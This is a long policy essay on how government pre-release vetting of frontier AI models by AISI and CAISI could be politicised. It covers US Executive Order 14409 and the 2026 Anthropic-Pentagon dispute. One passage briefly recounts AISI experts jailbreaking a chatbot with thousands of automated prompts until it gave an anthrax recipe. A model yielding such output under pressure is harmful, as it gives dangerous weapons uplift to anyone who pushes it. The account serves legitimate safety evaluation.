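# Politicisation risks in government vetting of frontier AI models, and how to define neutral standards

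## What government vetting of frontier models is, and what makes it political

In government vetting of frontier AI models, a state body tests or reviews a model before its developer releases it, then makes any decision that follows. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known vetting bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. Both test mainly for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

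Vetting becomes politicised when the interests or views of those in office, rather than the stated risk criteria, determine how a model or its developer fares. Some political aspects of vetting are proper, and knowing what testers do helps to identify them.

### What happens in an evaluation

The developer gives testers private access to the unreleased model, and the kind of access limits what they can learn. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers inspect the model's internals and retrain it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks.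 AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered.

The capability tests come next, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of them. Automated questions and tasks take a few days. If these turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on custom prompts and new lines of attack, including some manual probing by experts. A big jump in ability calls for several weeks of expert work, which can include uplift studies. These compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search. On those figures, testers given less than a week can do little beyond the automated tier.

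Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools and repeated tries, and it can change a test's result. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports on a joint test by the US and British institutes in 2024. The model alone scored well below human experts on most of the US institute's biology questions, but when the US team gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts.

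Testers also attack the safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop users from reaching dangerous capabilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, though of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other.

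In the last step, the evaluators report their findings and somebody acts on them. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2024, that was the developer. The two institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Sonnet before release, and Anthropic decided what to do. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute is not a regulator, does not label any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. Companies do act on the findings they receive. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate the user, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

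### Measuring, setting the limit, deciding

Public debate about vetting tends to conflate three separate acts: measuring what a model can do, setting the acceptable level of risk, and deciding what happens to one model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template that separates them, in which no model may add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that criminals will use AI to do X dollars' worth of damage online. Measuring means finding out how much a given model increases that likelihood, setting the acceptable risk means choosing X and Y, and deciding means comparing that increase with the limit and acting on the result.

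AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, comes close to pure measurement. The testers asked Anthropic's model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task they estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model averaged 16. AISI noted that the network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended one. It also noted that performance was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

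Whether the public should have such a model, by contrast, depends on how much risk people will accept for how much benefit, which no experiment can settle. Other industries have settled it in quite different ways. US aviation rules cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues point out that such numbers rest on judgements about the value of a life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be when evidence is thin. Experts have no special authority on those questions, and everyone has to live with the answers, so the choice should rest with people who are accountable to voters. A government that openly raises or lowers the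 limit for everyone is acting within its proper role.

Measurement should not depend on political judgement. If officials skew a test result, they mislead everyone who relies on it, whether those people favour strict or lax limits. Political judgement should also stay out of decisions about individual models, because the acceptable level of risk should already be settled by then. If officials reopen that question when they know whose model is under review, they are choosing which company gains as well as how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues favour setting limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Officials face a similar temptation, but they can also be tempted to find a risk unacceptable.

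The division is less clean than it sounds. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) warns that benchmarks can encode narrow ideas of what counts as success, and US regulators faced the same difficulty decades ago with toxic chemicals. In 1983 a committee of the National Academies distinguished risk assessment, which establishes the health effects of a hazard, from risk management, which weighs those effects against social, economic and political concerns. But the committee also found that risk assessment itself involves policy choices. For example, assessors must choose a mathematical model to estimate the cancer risk of a low dose from data on high doses, and the data may not be enough to settle which one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later complained that assessors were hiding safety margins in such choices, when a margin of safety is a value judgement for the officials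 who manage risk.

The committee proposed writing the choices down beforehand, in guidelines common to all agencies. In AI testing, the nearest counterpart to the dose curve is the elicitation budget, which sets how many attempts and tokens the model gets and which tools it can use. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on computing power changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. An official could therefore make one company's model look dangerous, or another's harmless, by changing the budget, without falsifying anything.

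Opinions differ on how separate the three acts should be within government. The 1983 committee advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation because it expected slower work and uncertain benefits. It preferred written assessments with independent scientific review. The Federation of American Scientists wants more separation for AI. It criticised the June 2026 US order on vetting for letting one official both set the standard and determine which models meet it.

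Setting the limit is the least developed of the three acts for frontier AI. AISI wrote in 2024 that it aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed the definition of acceptable risk as unsolved. Without a defined limit, companies set one implicitly each time they release a model, and an official who takes over the decision has measurements but no rule to apply to them. This is probably where individual cases are most open to political influence.

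### Politicisation, capture and democratic direction

The plainest form of politicisation is when officials delay a model because its developer's chief executive funds the opposition, even though the model scores below every published limit.

Industry capture occurs when companies control the evaluator meant to assess them, or its rules. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight process, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that this risked formalising collaboration with the companies under evaluation while excluding independent researchers and the communities that AI affects. Taking part in the group would not in itself give companies control, but a group of only executives and officials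 would have no independent members to resist it.

Legitimate policy changes by an elected government can look just as forceful. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. This was a general change of policy, made in public by an elected president, and it singled out no developer, even if one thinks it reckless.

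Real cases are often harder to sort because the same act can fit more than one description. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. This was politicisation if officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but a guard against capture if they feared that a recent employee would go easy on the company. Britain dealt with a similar worry less drastically. Ian Hogarth, the AISI chair and an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake in the company after joining the institute.

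### What makes a standard neutral

Outsiders can rarely prove that a vetting decision had a political motive, so it is more practical to check whether the rule left room for one. A standard is neutral when officials set it before the case begins, limit it to named risks and apply it the same way to all developers, and when a second qualified evaluator could reproduce the result.

If officials fix the rule before they know a model's results, they can't set the limit to fit those results. AISI does something similar when it preregisters its tests. Before its staff start testing a new model, they write down the methods, the scoring and the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. They leave the final prompts open because they have to adapt those to the model.

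Limiting vetting to named risks excludes other grounds an official might hold against a developer, such as its lawsuits, its donations or its refusal of a government contract. It also excludes appeals to "national security" that don't state how harm would occur. Some existing categories would need tighter wording to meet this standard. AISI's list includes chemical and biological misuse, which is fairly definite, but also "societal impacts", which includes whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs and which an official acting in bad faith could interpret very broadly.

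Equal application rules out favours as well as punishments. US administrative law already requires much of this. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an agency that licensed AI models could not use arbitrary or capricious criteria, and would have to support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and give a reasonable basis for failing a model. The elicitation budget also has to be equal, or two developers will face the same limit under different tests.

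Reproducibility rules out findings that must be taken on one office's word, and it is hard to achieve. In the joint Sonnet test of 2024, the US institute set 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The British institute used its own set of 47 challenges, and on the apprentice-level tasks the model came out ahead, 36% to 29%. NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, but a rule that held back any model better at hacking than those already on sale could have blocked Sonnet on the British results and cleared it on the American ones. A neutral standard therefore has to specify the tasks and the margin of error along with the limit. These details need not be public. AISI keeps its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and a secret test can still qualify if a second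 team with the right clearance can rerun it.

A government could meet all four conditions and still set a foolish limit. Neutrality protects developers and the public from favouritism, but how good the limit is still depends on ordinary politics.

### How vetting arose

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak launched the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. By AISI's account, 11 of them also agreed with the leading companies to collaborate on safety evaluations. The United States announced its own institute at about the same time, following Biden's executive order. The two institutes became partners in April 2024. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, 16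 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless mitigated.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the US institute formal access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The Sonnet test followed within months. Other countries copied the design, and Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US institute, counted ten such bodies in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Only one of the ten, the EU's AI Office, was a regulator.

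The US agreements outlasted the order behind them. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The government had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan. This is democratic direction as long as the directives are general, but it also gives the commerce secretary, a political appointee, a say in the terms of each company's testing.

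All of this was voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the federal government nor the companies had a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of British pre-release testing. In May 2026 some US officials wanted to go only a little further, with a right of first access to new models but no power to block them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The objection is fair, but consequences also give officials and companies a much stronger reason to distort the result.

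## Finding the points where political control can enter

Officials make eight decisions when vetting frontier models: which models to vet, which risks to test for, how hard to test for them, how to interpret the results, where to set the threshold, who gets early access, what to publish and which remedy to use. An official could bend any of these decisions for political reasons, and most leave traces that outsiders can look for. Many of the examples below come from the executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release.

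### The eight decisions

Under the order, the National Security Agency assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and determines whether it is a covered model, meaning one that meets the criteria for vetting. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says the benchmarking process behind this determination is classified. An official could therefore set the threshold just low enough to cover a disfavoured company's model, or just high enough to leave out a favoured company's, and neither company could check. The newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* adds that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Outsiders can look for cases where officials call in only one of two models with similar public scores, or where the criteria change around the time a particular model appears. Exemptions need the same scrutiny.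 *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026) reported a plan to exempt some models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can download. There may be good reasons for the exemption, but nobody can judge them until the government publishes them.

The order's test covers only cyber capabilities. Officials could widen the list of risks until it covers a company they dislike, or drop a category in which a favoured company's model does badly. A new category is suspicious if officials add it soon after a quarrel with a developer, and more so if nobody has explained how the harm would occur.

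Political control can also enter through the elicitation budget. A manager who wanted a particular result could give one model three weeks of testing with specialist tools and another an afternoon of automated questions. Evidence of this would be in the test logs, which should show the tokens, attempts, tools and staff time each model received.

After testing, someone has to interpret the scores. An official who sees them before the evaluators sign off could press for a more alarming or more reassuring reading, or for a different comparator (the existing model or tool against which testers measure added risk). Reporting lines are therefore worth watching. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, which it described as an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That doesn't show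 that anyone altered a finding. Comparing the evaluators' draft with the final version would provide better evidence.

The simplest way to abuse a threshold is to choose it after seeing the score. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. If so, officials could invent a threshold for each case. An observer can ask for a dated document that states the threshold and check that it predates the test result.

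Early access is a reward as well as a precaution. The order asks developers to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government select together. Just Security notes that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' head start may last. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said that the administration was now choosing which companies got the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not issue approvals for releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration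 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee secretly becomes a trusted partner before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. To detect this, an outsider would need the admission criteria and lists of the members and rejected applicants.

Officials who control publication can release a damaging finding about one company and withhold a similar finding about another. They can also share the rules selectively. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration finished its framework on 1 August and previewed it only to a selected group of companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, 28 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology,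 asked the president to publish it. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Observers can check for selective publication of test results by comparing the number of evaluations a government body reports with the number it publishes, and seeing which companies' results are missing.

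The last decision is the choice of remedy, since officials can respond to the same finding with a private warning, a request for a limited launch or an order that takes the model off the market. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. A harsher remedy for a similar finding is a sign of bias, but outsiders can spot this only if they can see both findings.

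### Concessions without orders

An official can benefit from these levers without using them, because a developer with a model awaiting release will think about what could go wrong and may offer officials something they want before anyone asks for it.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this makes sense. A hold is any government act that delays, restricts or withdraws a release. Let L be the developer's loss from a hold, and let q be the chance of a hold even if the developer does what officials want, since the model may really be dangerous. Refusing raises that chance to q + p. The expected cost of refusing is then (q + p) × L, while the expected cost of conceding is q × L plus c, the cost of the concession itself. The q terms cancel, and the developer concedes when

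c < p × L.

In a hypothetical case, a 19-day hold on a model that earns $10 million a day would cost the developer $190 million. If refusing a government demand adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a hold, then p = 0.2 and refusing adds p × L = $38 million to the developer's expected loss. The developer would agree to anything that costs less, which might include dropping a lawsuit against the government or hiring a minister's friend. Even at p = 0.02, the added expected loss is $3.8 million, far more than the cost of a flattering speech by the chief executive.

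The loss is large because developers make their money from a frontier model soon after release. Ball, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), argued that they have only a few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves less time to recover the model's cost. Launching late doesn't postpone the end of that period if rivals keep to their own schedules.

A developer's choice depends on its own estimate of p, and one harsh case can raise that estimate at every company in the industry. The Center for American Progress calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment when it agreed to limit its own launch two weeks later, but offers no inside evidence. OpenAI said only that it was acting at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Still, OpenAI very likely noticed how Anthropic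 had been treated.

A company that gives in to one demand invites more, and it may lose staff or customers who object. These harms belong in c, and a company that counts them may refuse a demand that seemed easy to accept.

The same arithmetic shows that a published, exclusive list of grounds would take away most of officials' leverage beyond what vetting is meant to give them. Suppose the law names the risks and thresholds that can justify a hold, and allows no others. A developer whose model falls below every threshold can then continue its lawsuit with little fear of a hold, because officials would have to find a pretext and defend it successfully. If that cuts p from 0.2 to 0.01, p × L drops from $38 million to $1.9 million. But p stays high when officials ask the developer to repair a weak safeguard, because leaving it weak may push the model over a listed threshold.

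This only works if the list is exclusive. A list ending with "or other national security concerns" would barely change p. Even a strict list wouldn't reduce p to zero, since officials could still test one model harder than another or punish the company through government contracts. A time limit on holds would reduce L. With a five-day limit and p still at 0.2, the figure falls to $10 million.

### Capture, control and chokepoints

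Older theories of regulation help predict who will use this discretion, and for what. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state can "selectively help or hurt" them, and established companies often most want protection from new rivals. They find a cash subsidy less attractive because newcomers would claim a share. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

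Stigler's study of truck weights is a closer parallel to AI testing. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads. Stigler found that the limits were looser where the roads were better. But they were also looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway. Companies or officials could likewise set an AI threshold to disadvantage a rival and justify it on technical grounds.

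Stigler's article is now the standard reference for regulatory capture, although the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler "overclaims", according to a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket. One of his predictions also fits AI badly. He expected small firms to get more than their share of the benefits, as small refineries did from oil import quotas, but the White House favoured large firms when it previewed its framework. However, Stigler was describing industries with many firms, and there are only a few frontier developers.

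In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain how politicians can control an agency without monitoring it constantly. Politicians decide in advance who must sign off, who supplies the information and who has to prove what. For example, US law required companies to prove a drug safe before selling it, but left it to regulators to prove a chemical dangerous. McCubbins and colleagues expect politicians to use such choices to "stack the deck" for the groups that supported the policy. The June 2026 order fits this pattern. According to Just Security, it directs the Treasury and other agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

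The theory also explains why Congress would struggle to reverse a politicised decision. In the model, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to a correction, and any of them who prefers the decision to the original bargain will block it. The president can also dismiss the heads of executive agencies and issue orders without asking Congress. Legislators who fear presidential influence therefore have to constrain the agency before it acts. The article describes the danger of an agency that can choose which politicians to please: "The power to choose is the power to manipulate, holdup, and extract." The same danger arises when an official can choose which AI developers to clear.

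Evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors and found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Neal Woods, writing in *Regulation and Governance*, used a survey of US state administrators and found that they perceived less influence by elected politicians on the content of rules where agencies had to carry out cost-benefit analyses or similar studies. This is mildly encouraging for designers of a vetting regime because it suggests that fixed procedures can shield an agency from politicians, although the finding is a correlation based on administrators' perceptions.

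Vetting also gives officials control over access to something scarce. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied how governments exploit networks that private firms built for efficiency. Such networks tend to run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can collect the information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no institution that could cut other countries off.

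Pre-release vetting offers both kinds of power. Officials see a model before its first outside users do, and they can influence who those users are. The leading Western developers are few and American-owned, which gives the US government authority over these hubs. Open models weaken the chokepoint because anyone can download them. Farrell and Newman likewise doubted that their theory applied to commodities with many suppliers.

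Their theory concerns coercion between states. Just Security applies it to a government's dealings with domestic companies, and describes a "Chokepoint State" that controls access in order to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. On this view, a voluntary scheme can serve those purposes well. Courts would quickly block a licensing requirement with no basis in statute, but a company that joins a voluntary scheme gets official status as a trusted partner and a say in choosing the other partners. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order gave no criteria for trusted partners, and urged companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to win the designation.

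Just Security wrote before the government had shown how it could pressure a company that did not cooperate. The order invoked no statute, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which carry civil and criminal penalties. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concluded that any company that refuses to take part now faces the threat of such controls.

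### From safety conditions to demands about speech

The concessions officials seek could include changes to a model's answers. Loesel (2026) made this argument in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, a month before the order. If a developer can't earn revenue from a model until the government approves it, officials can attach conditions to that approval. The first condition might be reasonable, such as proof that the model has guardrails against helping users build cyber weapons. A later administration might demand proof that the model produces nothing officials consider harmful, or ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

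Loesel cites China as a precedent. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. According to Loesel, the authorities designed a light requirement that applied after deployment, but regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model respected "core socialist values".

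The comparison with China is limited because its regulators were extending a long-standing policy of internet censorship when they began registering algorithms, and American officials would have to contend with the courts. But developers' incentives support Loesel's worry. A developer loses almost nothing by softening a model's answers on a few political topics, and outsiders would find it hard to notice, so this may be one of the first concessions a nervous company offers. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are quite different from Loesel's, also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding content changes as a condition of release.

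Loesel proposed keeping testing voluntary and leaving it to CAISI, with developers sharing new models a few weeks before release. This would remove the formal veto, but it would protect developers only if they could refuse without being penalised elsewhere. After the June export controls, they could no longer count on that.

### Opportunity, intent and muddle

None of this proves that any US official has used vetting for political ends. Anthropic's case had a possible motive, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed disdain for the company. But *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the big question after 12 June as whether the government was singling Anthropic out or starting a policy for the whole industry, and within two weeks OpenAI's newest model was also waiting for approval. This counts against a simple grudge but doesn't rule out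 favouritism, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, grants that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

Officials could also treat two companies differently because they are disorganised, without favouring either. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described case-by-case interventions with few published standards, which left companies "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". It also reported a clash between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the departure of technical advisers. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. If disorganisation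 is the cause, uneven treatment should hurt the government's friends about as often as its critics over many cases.

The largest developers may also gain from discretion. Just Security argues that companies confident of their access to officials can get more from shaping executive decisions than from comprehensive legislation. The coalition letter says that a framework shared only with the biggest companies could entrench them and enable regulatory capture. Tech Policy Press notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, which does little to ease that concern.

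Some of the evidence points the other way. The planned exemption for lower-cost open models would spare some of the big companies' competitors from review. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security reads this as an attempt to keep out competitors, but a company happy with pure discretion would have little reason to ask for them. Holds also hurt the large developers that are supposed to benefit, which may lose money even if they gain ground on smaller rivals. As Ball observed, nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies the government allows.

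Where the interests of officials and companies do coincide, political control and industry capture can reinforce each other. Officials get companies that volunteer favours, and the companies get a say in the rules and some protection from newcomers. This arrangement also makes abuse harder to detect. McCubbins and colleagues describe how legislators save effort by relying on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from the people an agency affects. In vetting, developers with models under review and partners with early access know the most, but they also have the most to lose by complaining. Other companies have good reason to complain but can't see what happened.

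## How the United States vetted models in 2026

The June 2026 holds on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a military contract. The dispute had nothing to do with vetting, but it is the main reason people suspected the holds were political.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't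 directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

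On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation for companies whose products could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

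Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and formally determined on 3 March that the company posed a risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic later argued that the government would not have required a real saboteur to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The six-month period is weak evidence by itself, since replacing software across a military takes time.

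### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked one designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August.

She found the government's written case thin. It was a four-page memorandum that officials produced after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

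Lin concluded that the officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. She also held that they had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand, misapplied the statute and acted arbitrarily. The officials' own conduct weakened their case. They had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. After the designation they kept negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". By August they were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. When she ruled, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

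The government won the other case, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

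The majority therefore accepted, under a different law, much the same mistrust that Lin had rejected as a ground for punishment. Some of the difference comes from the statutes, but most of it seems to come from how far each court was willing to defer to the Pentagon on security. Lin treated the officials' statements and conduct as evidence of their real reason, while the majority asked whether a defence secretary could hold the stated reason.

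On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

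The length of the case matters for the design of a vetting regime. Lin issued her injunction within a month, but her final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's post, and a frontier model may earn most of its money in less time than that. She also had unusually good evidence, because the president and the defence secretary had stated their grievances in public. An official who kept quiet about disliking a developer would be much harder to catch.

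The dispute also affected other companies. Lin found that the government's actions had chilled speech. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified Pentagon work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google still filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

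In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking skills, and the White House began drafting an order on how to review such models. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. He signed a milder version on 2 June. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, noted that it cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any licensing.

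The review process is in section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as Executive Order 14409 is formally called. It has four steps:

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
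2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will count.
3. The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed, this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST.
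4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, quotes conditions meant to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during that time.

The 30 days cover only the time before release to trusted partners, and the public may wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and the developer then gave partners a two-week head start, the public would get the model about six weeks after the developer handed it over.

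None of the four steps is a decision to approve or block a release. The order bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, officials used a power they hold under another law. The Center for American Progress considers this a stark contradiction of the order's promise. Legally it may not be, because the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises and does not limit powers that officials hold under other laws.

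### The letter of 12 June

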